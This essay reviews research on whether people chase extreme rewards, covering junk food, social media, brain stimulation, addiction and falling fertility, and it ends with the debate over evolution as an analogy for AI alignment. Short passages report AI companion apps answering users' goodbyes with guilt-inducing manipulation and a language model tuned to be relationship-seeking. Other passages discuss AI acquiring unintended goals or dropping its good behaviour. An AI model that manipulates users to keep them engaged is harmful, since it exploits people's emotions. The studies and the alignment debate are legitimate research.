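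A small Japanese trial found a larger effect. Hamano and colleagues (2024) gave nine overweight men each diet for a week, and the men ate about 814 more calories a day on the ultra-processed one. But ultra-processed food does not always cause weight gain. Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) delivered free food to 55 adults in England, who spent eight weeks on each diet. Both diets followed official British nutritional advice. Participants lost about 2 percent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 percent on ultra-processed food. Recipe and portion size evidently matter as well as processing.

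Eating an extra 500 calories a day is enough to cause obesity if it continues, but it is much less extreme than the beetles' behavior. Hall's participants ate perhaps a fifth more than they otherwise would have, and they did not abandon other activities to eat.

### Social media and AI companions

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), economists led by Hunt Allcott paid randomly chosen American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. After the payments ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. A much larger study of the six weeks before the 2020 US election found well-being gains of 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram.

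*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tried to separate wanting to use an app from failing to stop. About 2,000 Americans installed software that recorded their phone use. One randomly chosen group could set their own daily time limits on each app but weren't paid to do so. Their use of social media and similar apps fell by 16 percent, or about 22 minutes a day. Another group was paid to cut down for three weeks and continued to use the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that past use had been increasing present use. *Digital Addiction* used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

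That figure is large, though it depends on the model's assumptions. It also implies that more than two-thirds of use would remain even with perfect self-control. Participants only partly foresaw their own lapses, which limits how well they can plan around their weaknesses as Turner described.

AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, could exploit the human drive for social contact. They are always available and seldom critical. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72 percent of American teenagers had used one at least once. But 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with the chatbots.

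Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, varying the type of conversation and whether it was by text or voice. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But because participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behavior more directly. In trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a language model's inner workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Moderately relationship-seeking models appealed to people most and the most extreme versions appealed less, so preference had a peak, as it did in Hanson's pigeons. The result is still troubling, because over a month people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them and more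 inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

### Sought and supplied extremes

People sometimes seek an extreme, as when someone tries many substances to find the most intense pleasure, but a company can also supply one by developing a snack through long testing. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* notes that sugar and fat are both rewarding, and that chocolate producers have tuned their recipes for the greatest effect. A recommendation system does similar tuning continuously, scoring a vast number of posts by how likely a particular user is to watch or respond and then showing the highest-scoring ones.

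The difference matters for both readings of the human case. If people seek extremes, human values themselves push toward strange outcomes. If companies supply the extremes, the pressure comes from an outside optimizer with its own goal, usually revenue, and human values are only vulnerable to it. In terms of the optimizer's curse, a person can stay in the top row of the table while a company searches the bottom row for them, scoring options by sales or clicks.

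Some companion apps can keep people engaged after they have decided to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that more than a third of the farewells they examined received an emotionally manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

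It isn't always clear whether people seek out a stimulus or are supplied with it. Companies learn what to make from what people buy, and customers sometimes ask for stronger products. Drug dependence can begin with a supplied product and end with a determined search. One useful test is to let subjects control the strength themselves. Bose's fish, given a free choice, went for nearly the largest shells, while Allcott's participants reduced their exposure when they could set their own limits.

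### Tools against temptation

Barrett thought that people, unlike birds, could escape supernormal stimuli. She wrote that recognizing one is the most important step, because it allows the intellect to overrule instinct. People do act on such knowledge when they keep sweets out of the house, delete apps and set timers. They also have many other things competing for their time, whereas the beetles on the bottles seemed to ignore the alternatives.

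But self-control has not prevented mild excess from becoming common, even if people rarely give themselves over entirely to one stimulus. Ultra-processed food supplied 55 percent of the calories Americans ate between 2021 and 2023, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and about 40 percent of adults had obesity.

GLP-1 drugs reduce appetite by imitating a gut hormone. In a 68-week trial, people taking one of these drugs, semaglutide, lost an average of 14.9 percent of their weight, compared with 2.4 percent for people taking a placebo. Many users say they think about food less. In Gallup's surveys, the share of American adults injecting GLP-1 drugs for weight loss rose from 5.8 percent in early 2024 to 12.4 percent in 2025. The obesity rate, based on self-reported height and weight, fell from 39.9 percent in 2022 to 37.0 percent in 2025. The timing suggests that the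 drugs contributed, though these surveys cannot prove it.

Millions of people pay for these drugs to make eating less tempting, which fits poorly with the view that people want as much reward as they can get. Someone would have a reason to do this only if they cared about something besides the pleasure of food, such as health, appearance or playing with their children.

However, this protection is fragile. Within a year of stopping semaglutide, participants regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. In a large study of American patients without diabetes, about 65 percent stopped taking their GLP-1 drug within a year, some because of cost or side effects. These drugs also arrived decades after the foods they counteract, following a long search by another industry.

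## How many people pursue direct reward when they can get it?

Snacks and apps reach the brain's reward circuits through the senses. An electrode can stimulate those circuits directly, and many drugs change the circuits' chemistry, so both come closer to wireheading than any food does. If people want reward above all else, those who have tried an electrode or a strong drug should rarely give it up.

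### Electrodes in rats and people

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the animals a lever that delivered a brief current. According to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats returned for more stimulation at 36 of the sites, nearly half, and avoided it at 11.

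The rats neglected everything else only under some conditions. In a 1965 experiment that offered food for only one hour a day, some rats spent that hour pressing a lever for brain stimulation and starved. Rats that could stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks generally ate and slept enough to stay healthy.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave similar controls to a few patients. He described two of them in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963). A man with narcolepsy used his button largely to keep himself awake. A man with epilepsy most often pressed a button that gave him the frustrating sense of being about to recall a memory. Heath concluded that people may stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. A third patient, described in 1972, pressed up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff took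 the device away. Heath was trying to change this man's homosexuality, in an experiment that later writers have widely condemned.

The most extreme human case is a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, took her case as proof that deep brain stimulation can be addictive. According to their description, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. She also tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, but always demanded the device back soon afterward.

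Surgeons have since implanted deep brain electrodes in well over 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease, and reports of compulsive use are rare. But surgeons usually target areas that control movement, and most patients can adjust the current only within set limits. The human cases therefore show that self-stimulation can come to dominate a person's life, but not how often this would happen if anyone could get an electrode.

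It is also unclear what the electrode supplies. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, used rats' facial expressions to measure pleasure. Changing the rats' levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, affected how strongly they pursued a reward but not how much they seemed to enjoy it. Someone could therefore come to want a drug more and more without liking it any better.

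### Redish's model of addiction

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish gave a mathematical account of how this could happen. Many scientists think that bursts of dopamine signal the reward prediction error, which is zero for an ordinary reward that the learner fully expects. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the drug. Redish proposed that learning can never cancel the part of the signal that the drug causes.

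Suppose an animal moves from one situation, *k*, to another, *l*, where it receives a reward R. V is the learned value of a situation, and D is the extra dopamine from the drug. The prediction error δ is then

δ = max{γᵈ[R(l) + V(l)] − V(k) + D(l), D(l)},

where γᵈ reduces the value of rewards that arrive after a delay *d*. The animal then updates the value of the first situation:

V(k) ← V(k) + ηδ,

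where η is the learning rate. With an ordinary reward, D is zero and the model uses only the first expression in the braces, without the drug term.

The table uses the reward (R = 1) and drug effect (D = 0.025) from Redish's simulations. For simplicity, the calculation uses a learning rate of 0.5, with no delay and no further value after the reward.

| Times received | Error, ordinary reward | Learned value, ordinary reward | Error, drug | Learned value, drug |
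|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.025 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.256 | 0.897 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.025 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 2.184 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 13.434 |

For the first few doses, the drug's learned value rises like that of any other reward. After that, every dose adds 0.0125, and by the thousandth dose the drug's value is more than 13 times that of the ordinary reward. The value keeps growing because the error can never fall below D. If the drug instead added 0.025 to the usual error, its value would settle at 1.025 and the animal would treat it as a slightly better reward.

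In Redish's simulations, raising the cost reduced drug taking about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. The simulated animals still chose a competing reward if it was large enough. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the drug's value really grows forever, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made dopamine slightly less effective after each dose, all the values stayed finite but the behavior was similar.

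The model makes an unusual prediction about an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone precedes food, and an experimenter then adds a light to the tone. The rat already expects the food, so it learns little about the light. But if a drug always produces a positive error, a rat that receives the drug instead of food should learn about the light too.

When Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tried this with cocaine in 2007, the rats showed ordinary blocking, contrary to the prediction. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, thought nicotine would be a better test because it increases the bursts of dopamine that are supposed to signal the error. They found blocking in rats that received food but not in rats that received nicotine, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The nicotine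 rats also showed no reliable learning about the second cue even when nothing should have blocked it, so there was little for blocking to reduce. The best support for the model came from only seven rats, which had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue.

Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes another failed prediction. Rats learned to get equal doses of cocaine from two levers. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, but the results did not fit. Redish now suggests that most animals take a drug to maintain a certain level of it in the body, and that runaway values may occur only in a minority. He says most of the nicotine rats showed normal blocking, although Jaffe and colleagues found no significant blocking in the nicotine group as a whole.

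### How many users become dependent

Surveys of people also suggest that only a minority of users become dependent, at least for most drugs. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, used interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They counted anyone who had ever had at least three of nine signs as dependent. The signs included withdrawal symptoms, failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite known harm. Drug Policy Facts quotes estimates of users' lifetime chance of becoming dependent from a later survey, published by Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011).

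| Drug | Had tried it, 1990–92 | Users who had become dependent, 1990–92 | Lifetime chance for a user, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 75.6% | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | not given |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Psychedelics | 10.6% | 4.9% | not given |

Nicotine is the clear exception, since the later survey suggests that most of its users become dependent. It also counts against the idea that the most intense pleasures are the most addictive, because few smokers describe the pleasure of a cigarette as overwhelming.

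The heroin figure is uncertain because few people in the sample had used it, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 34 percent. Household surveys also miss people who are in prison, living on the street or dead from an overdose. The figures for 1990–92 include anyone who had tried a drug even once, while among weekly cocaine users about half are dependent, though this is partly because dependence causes frequent use.

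Drug users also choose to try drugs, and the people who refuse might have been at greater or lesser risk. Surgery is a better test in this respect, because patients receive opioids for reasons unrelated to any taste for them. Chad Brummett and colleagues (2017) followed about 36,000 American surgical patients who had not taken opioids in the year before their operations. About 6 percent were still filling opioid prescriptions three to six months later, compared with 0.4 percent of similar people who had not had surgery. Some of the 6 percent were probably still in pain, so the share who became addicted was smaller. But most of these patients took modest doses for a short time.

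Dependence is also much less severe than what Portenoy's patient had. A smoker who can't quit may still hold a job and raise children. The surveys therefore overstate how often a drug displaces everything else in a person's life, even if they undercount the worst cases.

### Recovery and the Vietnam veterans

Most people who become dependent on a drug eventually recover. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated the lifetime chance of remission at 84 percent for nicotine, 91 percent for alcohol, 97 percent for cannabis and 99 percent for cocaine. Half of the cases of cocaine dependence ended within about 5 years, but this took about 14 years for alcohol and about 26 for nicotine. People in remission may still use the drug, and they may relapse.

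The timing of recovery is hard to explain with Redish's original model. In the model, every dose makes the drug more valuable, so people should find it harder to quit the longer they have been dependent. But in national surveys, a roughly constant share of those still dependent recovers each year, however long they have been dependent. Capping the drug's value would make the model fit the surveys better, but it would not explain why people quit.

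The best-known evidence on recovery comes from American soldiers in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to find. Lee Robins of Washington University in St. Louis led a study of enlisted men who returned to the United States in September 1971. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about a fifth had become addicted there. Fewer than 1 percent had been addicted before they went. The army tested the men's urine before departure, and those who failed had to stay for a short detoxification.

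About 5 percent of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam became addicted again within a year of coming home, and 12 percent did so within three years. These low rates surprised experts, who were used to seeing most patients relapse after treatment. The rates differ partly because clinics treat people who couldn't quit on their own. The soldiers had also left behind the war and the places and friends they associated with heroin, and the drug was more expensive at home.

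The study supports both readings of the human case. Narcotic addiction rose from under 1 percent to about 20 percent when a strong drug became easy to get, so ordinary life in America had been protecting many vulnerable men. But most of them lost the addiction when their circumstances changed again, which would be surprising if heroin had permanently replaced their other values. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* criticizes dopamine-based models for leaving out such social and psychological causes, and argues that they therefore predict relapse and recovery poorly.

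### Sweet water, company and cocaine

Animal experiments can test the effect of circumstances more directly by offering an alternative to the drug. In earlier experiments, rats had worked harder for cocaine than for sweet water when only one of them was available. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues in Serge Ahmed's laboratory in Bordeaux let rats choose one of two levers on each trial. One lever delivered cocaine into the bloodstream, and the other gave access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the saccharin.

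Redish suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, with habit driving the repeated pressing and deliberation driving the choice. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a later paper from Ahmed's laboratory, gives a simpler explanation. Cocaine is a stimulant, so a rat that has just had several doses presses harder for anything. When the researchers left ten minutes between rewards, the same gap as between trials in the choice test, the stimulation had time to wear off, and the rats worked about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. This result favors the simpler explanation, although habit may still have some influence.

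Even after heavy cocaine use, fewer than 15 percent of the rats kept choosing the drug. In other experiments, a similar minority crossed an electrified floor to reach cocaine.

Marco Venniro and colleagues reported a comparable result for social contact in 2018. Rats that had learned to take methamphetamine or heroin could choose between a dose and a minute with another rat. They nearly always chose the other rat, even those that scored high on a test for addiction-like behavior. But they switched back toward the drug when the experimenters delayed the social contact or punished them for choosing it. Social contact protected mice less completely. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, four 15-minute sessions with another mouse reversed a preference for a place where the mice had received cocaine, but four later cocaine sessions restored it.

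Critics point out that the outcome depends on how an experiment is set up. A sweet taste is immediate, while an injected drug takes a little longer to act. Long gaps between trials also prevent an animal from building up as much cocaine in its body as it would in a binge. Many more rats prefer the drug after long daily access to heroin than after long daily access to cocaine. Monkeys can also behave very differently. In a 1978 experiment by Thomas Aigner and Robert Balster, rhesus monkeys chose between cocaine and food every 15 minutes for eight days. They took cocaine almost every time and lost weight.

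The rat studies show that a drug's direct effect on the brain does not automatically outweigh ordinary rewards, even in animals that cannot reason about the future. The monkey studies show that it sometimes does outweigh them when the species, dose and schedule are different.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a purer form of direct reward, a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life. Once inside, you would believe they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse, which he took as evidence that they care about actually doing things and being a certain kind of person. Most people do refuse when researchers ask them, including 84 percent of the students in a survey by Dan Weijers.

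Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply reluctant to leave the life they knew. In a 2010 paper he reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose whether to stay or to unplug and go to their real life. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, most should unplug.

De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in an experience machine and could leave it for their real life. Of those told nothing about that life, 46 percent chose to stay in the machine. When the real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay. When it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. The groups were small, but attachment to the familiar explains why some people would refuse to enter the machine, as Nozick expected.

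It can't easily account for the roughly half who would leave everything they knew for an unknown reality. De Brigard's question also differs from Nozick's in that students who stay in the machine keep their present life, with its disappointments. They aren't choosing maximum pleasure, and may be choosing particular friends and projects. Psychologists call a preference for one's present situation status quo bias, but someone whose values formed around particular people has a reason to want to keep those people, much as Hibbard did not want a recording in place of his wife.

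More people accept artificial pleasure when the method is less strange. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 percent would enter the machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave similarly pleasant experiences. Fear of the apparatus and being cut off from others seems to explain many refusals, so the 84 percent in Weijers's survey probably overstates how firmly people reject artificial pleasure.

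### Foresight, cost and access

Most people avoid lasting capture by direct reward because they never try it, stop after trying it, or recover. If they avoid capture only because such rewards are expensive or hard to get, cheap and reliable versions could capture many more people.

Foresight probably explains much of the refusal by people who have never tried a drug. They have seen or heard what addiction does, and they avoid situations that could change what they want, as Turner's account predicts. Nobody is known to have bought a brain electrode for pleasure, although the story of Olds's rats is famous. This is weak evidence about human values, because the operation is dangerous and no reputable surgeon would perform it. Foresight also does not always protect people who are already addicted to a reward. Portenoy's patient understood her problem well enough to ask for help and still could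 not keep to her decision.

Access to a drug affects how many people become addicted, as the rise in addiction among soldiers in Vietnam shows. Tobacco and alcohol, which are legal and cheap, also account for far more dependence than any illegal drug. But lack of access can't fully explain why the veterans recovered. About half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam used heroin again after coming home, so they could get it, and most of those who used it did not become addicted again.

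What people give up by using a drug is harder to separate from their values. In laboratory studies, people choose cocaine less often when they are offered more money instead, and some treatment programs apply this by giving patients vouchers for staying off drugs. A cocaine user who takes the money is still weighing the drug against other things. Someone who quits heroin to keep a marriage is also avoiding a loss, but it is a loss only because the marriage matters to them.

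If a cheap drug gave a strong and lasting reward without affecting health, work or relationships, its use would show how much of people's restraint depends on external consequences. No known drug has all these features. Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine assumes away the expense and the harm to health, but not the loss of other people. People's answers about an imaginary machine are also poor evidence of what they would do after a week in a real one.

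## Does low fertility show where evolved drives lead?

Hundreds of millions of people use contraception, while very few have ever controlled an electrode in their own brain. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet the richest and safest people in history have fewer children than their poorer ancestors did. Writers on AI risk often cite this as the clearest case of minds departing from what the process that shaped them favored.

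### Fertility in rich countries

The total fertility rate for a given year is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at that year's rate for each age. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the American rate fell from 3.65 in 1960 to a record low of 1.57 in 2025. Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for the European Union in 2024, the lowest since Eurostat's series began in 2001.

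South Korea's fertility rate is lower still, although it has begun to recover. It rose by 0.05 to 0.8 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports a rate of 0.95 for the first quarter of 2026. If a rate of 0.8 continued, each generation would be about 38 percent as large as the one before.

Annual fertility rates exaggerate the decline when women postpone having children. Mann (2026), in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, notes that American births would have fallen further if births to women over 30 had not risen. But delay can't explain the whole decline, since the European Union's rate has stayed well below 2.1 for twenty years.

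The demographic transition is the long decline in deaths, and then in births, that accompanies economic development. In most of Europe, the fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three began in the late nineteenth century and lasted until about 1970, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*.

Low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate in *Terra Incognita* that humanity is now probably below replacement. They find that most of the fall in fertility has occurred in poor and middle-income countries and among women with less money and schooling. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026) reports their projection that world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056. The United Nations had expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

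### Do small families pay off later?

Having fewer children might still spread a person's genes if those children did so well that they left more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this with records of 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants up to 2009.

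Small families did bring advantages in money and education. Compared with children from families of seven or more, those from families of one or two had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and adult family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, and were much more likely to go to university. Most of these advantages lasted, in weaker form, to the parents' great-grandchildren. The educational benefit was largest in families that were already well off.

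To measure genetic success, the researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. They then weighted that number by relatedness and added up the results:

estimated fitness = Σ rᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the expected number of further children and rᵢ is 0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild, 0.125 for a great-grandchild and so on. A grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children would therefore add 0.4.

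In the study, fitness rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children and showed no sign of leveling off even in the largest families. If having a small family eventually increased fitness, fitness should have peaked at some moderate number of children. People had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximized their fitness.

The study covers one generation in one part of Sweden, and its fitness measure assumes that the birth and death rates of 2009 continue. Wealth might matter more in a future famine or war. But Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reports that modelers have found it very hard to construct conditions in which small, wealthy families outlast large ones. She knows of no evidence that low-fertility families eventually turn their advantages into more descendants.

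### Why people have fewer children

The simplest explanation for low fertility is that evolution gave people a desire for sex and status but no particular concern with family size. Contraception then separated sex from births, and two centuries have been too short for selection to respond. Modern contraceptives make small families easier to achieve, but they can't have started the decline, because European fertility was falling long before the contraceptive pill appeared in 1960, as couples limited births by other means, such as withdrawal and abstinence.

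On another account, parents have fewer children so they can invest more in each. Children on a farm help produce food, while children in a modern economy need long schooling before they earn anything. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* points out that lower child mortality also makes the investment safer. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once helped their children survive and reproduce. Nearly all children now survive, so further wealth adds little to reproductive success, but parents keep striving for it. The Swedish results fit Kaplan's account well.

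Status competition could reduce fertility even among people who aren't thinking about their children's prospects. Prestigious jobs often require years of training and long hours, so the people who get them tend to have children late or not at all. Others may imitate successful people's whole way of life, including their small families, without knowing which parts of it led to success.

Such imitation is one of several cultural explanations. Relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children and may encourage people to have them, so family size could also fall when people move away from their kin and spend more time with friends and colleagues. Colleran suggests that different causes may start a decline, spread it and maintain it. For instance, education costs might persuade the first couples to have fewer children, while imitation spreads the habit to people with little chance of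 a prestigious career. Imitation would then help explain why fertility is now falling among poorer women too.

People did not pursue sex without limit when contraception almost eliminated the risk of unwanted pregnancy. An unlimited desire for sex should have led them to have far more of it, but in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the share of adults under 65 who reported having sex at least weekly fell from 55 percent in 1990 to 37 percent in 2024. Pornography and fewer marriages may account for part of the drop.

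Status competition is more worrying because it has no natural stopping point. If parents want their child to do better than other people's children, each family's extra spending on tutoring gives the others a reason to spend more. Couples making unremarkable choices can together produce an extreme result that none of them intended, as in South Korea, where birth rates are low enough to shrink the next generation by more than half.

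### Ice cream, sucralose and birth control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this history in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). People inherited a taste for sweetness from ancestors who needed energy, and then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Birth control similarly lets people enjoy sex without the births that made the pleasure useful to genes. Someone who knew only what selection had favored would have struggled to predict either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the link between an AI's training and its eventual aims to be "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

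People also prefer ice cream to salted animal fat drenched in honey. An observer who knew that humans evolved to like sugar, fat and salt might guess that the honeyed fat would be their favorite food. By weight, an equal mixture of honey and fat would be roughly 40 percent sugar and 50 percent fat, while ice cream is about 20 percent sugar and a little over 10 percent fat. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares on unpredictability, but it also shows people choosing a milder food over a more extreme one that they could easily make at home.

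William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that evolution is a poor guide to how hard AI alignment will be. AI developers try to make good behavior carry over to unfamiliar situations, whereas nobody was guiding evolution toward creatures that would maximize their fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. Developers can also test a system in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to expose its flaws, and correct its behavior in detail. They can partly inspect its internal workings, and they can discourage a general desire for power, which evolution often rewarded.

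Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had mistaken one premise for the whole argument. On Gillen's reading, the book uses evolution only to show that the relationship between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. It reaches its stronger conclusion by adding that some of the complications are hard to notice, some are hard to fix, and others appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or built more AIs. One critic answered that the book does not separate these steps so carefully, and that it needed to explain what happens when developers examine a system and adjust its training.

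Gillen's defense makes the argument more plausible by relying less on the human case. If evolution is used only to support the premise that training can produce unexpected preferences, contraception is good evidence for it. Birth rates can't support the remaining premises, which need separate evidence.

Quintin Pope questions whether ice cream is an example of training gone wrong. A person who eats it gets a reward and becomes more inclined to eat it again, which is what reinforcement learning should produce. Evolution built the reward circuitry but then had no influence on what any individual learned. An ancient hunter and a modern ice cream eater are therefore two learners who grew up in different surroundings. An example of the failure that worries Yudkowsky would need a single learner who behaves one way during training and another afterward.

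Pope's critics respond that developers also eventually lose control over what an AI experiences, and from then on they have chosen only its reward mechanism, as evolution did. Even if they are right about AI, Pope's account helps explain why people use contraception. Sex is still rewarding with a condom, so learning from reward gives a couple no reason to avoid using one.

### A goal nobody could think about

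Early humans had no concept of genes or inclusive genetic fitness. Selection could favor people who enjoyed sex or cared for their babies, but it could not favor people who wanted to spread their genes, because nobody could form that wish. Soares makes this point himself. Critics of the analogy go further and argue that people may lack the goal simply because the concept came too late for selection to act on it. If so, people's indifference to fitness is weak evidence about a learner that understands its trainers' aims from the start.

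People now know about inclusive fitness, but learning about it rarely changes what they want. A biology student who understands it doesn't usually decide to have ten children. This suggests that discovering what process produced our values doesn't by itself shift them toward what that process selected for.

Missing concepts also can't fully explain low fertility. People have had the concepts of children and grandchildren for as long as they have had language, and a strong wish for as many as possible would have had much the same effect as a wish to spread genes. If Turner is right that genes cannot attach rewards to learned concepts, evolution had no direct way to create that wish. It could make a baby's face appealing, which encourages people to look after the babies they have but doesn't give them a number of children to aim for.

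### Human numbers as a measure of success

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and writer, thinks the analogy supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that the right test is how many copies of human genes exist, regardless of what people have in mind when they reproduce. (A "sharp left turn" is Soares's term for a sudden leap in a system's abilities that ends its good behavior.) There are more than 8 billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. By that standard, intelligence was an enormous success for the genes that produced it.

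Cannell adds that an evolutionary equivalent of AI catastrophe would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. Archaeologists have found no ruins from such a species. He concedes that humans would not be here to look if their own ancestors had died out this way, but they might still have found traces of other species that did.

A commenter on the essay objected that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when the species suffers, and does not favor large populations. In an invented example where each offspring has one parent, a share *p* of the population carries a certain gene. Each non-carrier leaves 1.05 − 0.15*p* surviving offspring, and each carrier leaves 0.05 more, so the gene spreads. When the gene is rare, the population grows by about 5 percent per generation. Once everyone carries it, each individual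 leaves only 0.95 offspring, and the population shrinks by 5 percent per generation.

By the commenter's standard, humans don't do what selection favors, since many could raise their genes' share of the next generation but choose not to. Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, which limits how far such a harmful gene can spread. Most biologists consider selection between species much weaker than selection among individuals, so the commenter describes what evolution favors more accurately. Cannell is still right that the mismatch between people's aims and their genes' success has not been disastrous for the genes so far. For most of history, people who sought food, safety and healthy children spread their genes by doing so.

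In the same debate, another participant replied that the world's fertility rate was still 2.3 and that groups with more children would replace those with fewer. The estimate that humanity has now dropped below replacement weakens the first point, but it doesn't mean that extinction is near. If the whole world adopted the current American rate, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the one before, and a population of 9 billion would take roughly 35 generations, or a thousand years, to fall to 300,000.

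Selection would also act throughout that time. In the Swedish study, people with more children went on to have more descendants, so any heritable tendency to want larger families should gradually spread. Culture may change too quickly for this to matter. Religious communities such as the Amish have kept their birth rates high, but largely through shared norms, and their children can leave.

### Departing from fitness and going to extremes

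Low fertility shows that human drives have departed from genetic fitness, but not that they have become extreme. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* likewise notes that people did not develop a boundless desire for sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, and that nobody starves because they are too busy eating it. The review adds that sugar-rich diets lead to obesity, which harms health and fertility, so sucralose may bring people closer to what selection favored.

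Having as many children as possible would itself be an extreme outcome, and modern medicine lets men pursue it with little effort. Suppose a man donates sperm once a week, each donation fills five vials, and one vial in ten leads to a birth. He would father 26 children a year, or 520 in twenty years, without raising any of them. Clinics and governments often limit how many families may use one donor, but such limits are hard to enforce when people arrange donations informally online.

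A few men have come close to this. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating sperm to new parents. He had fathered at least 550 children and had misled parents about the number. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, says he has more than 100 children through sperm donation. Cannell thinks prolific donors consciously pursue something like genetic fitness. But donors give other reasons, such as helping childless couples, and some never chose to father so many children. Dutch gynecologists reported in 2025 that at least 85 donors had each fathered 25 or more children, partly because clinics had used their sperm more often than the rules allowed.

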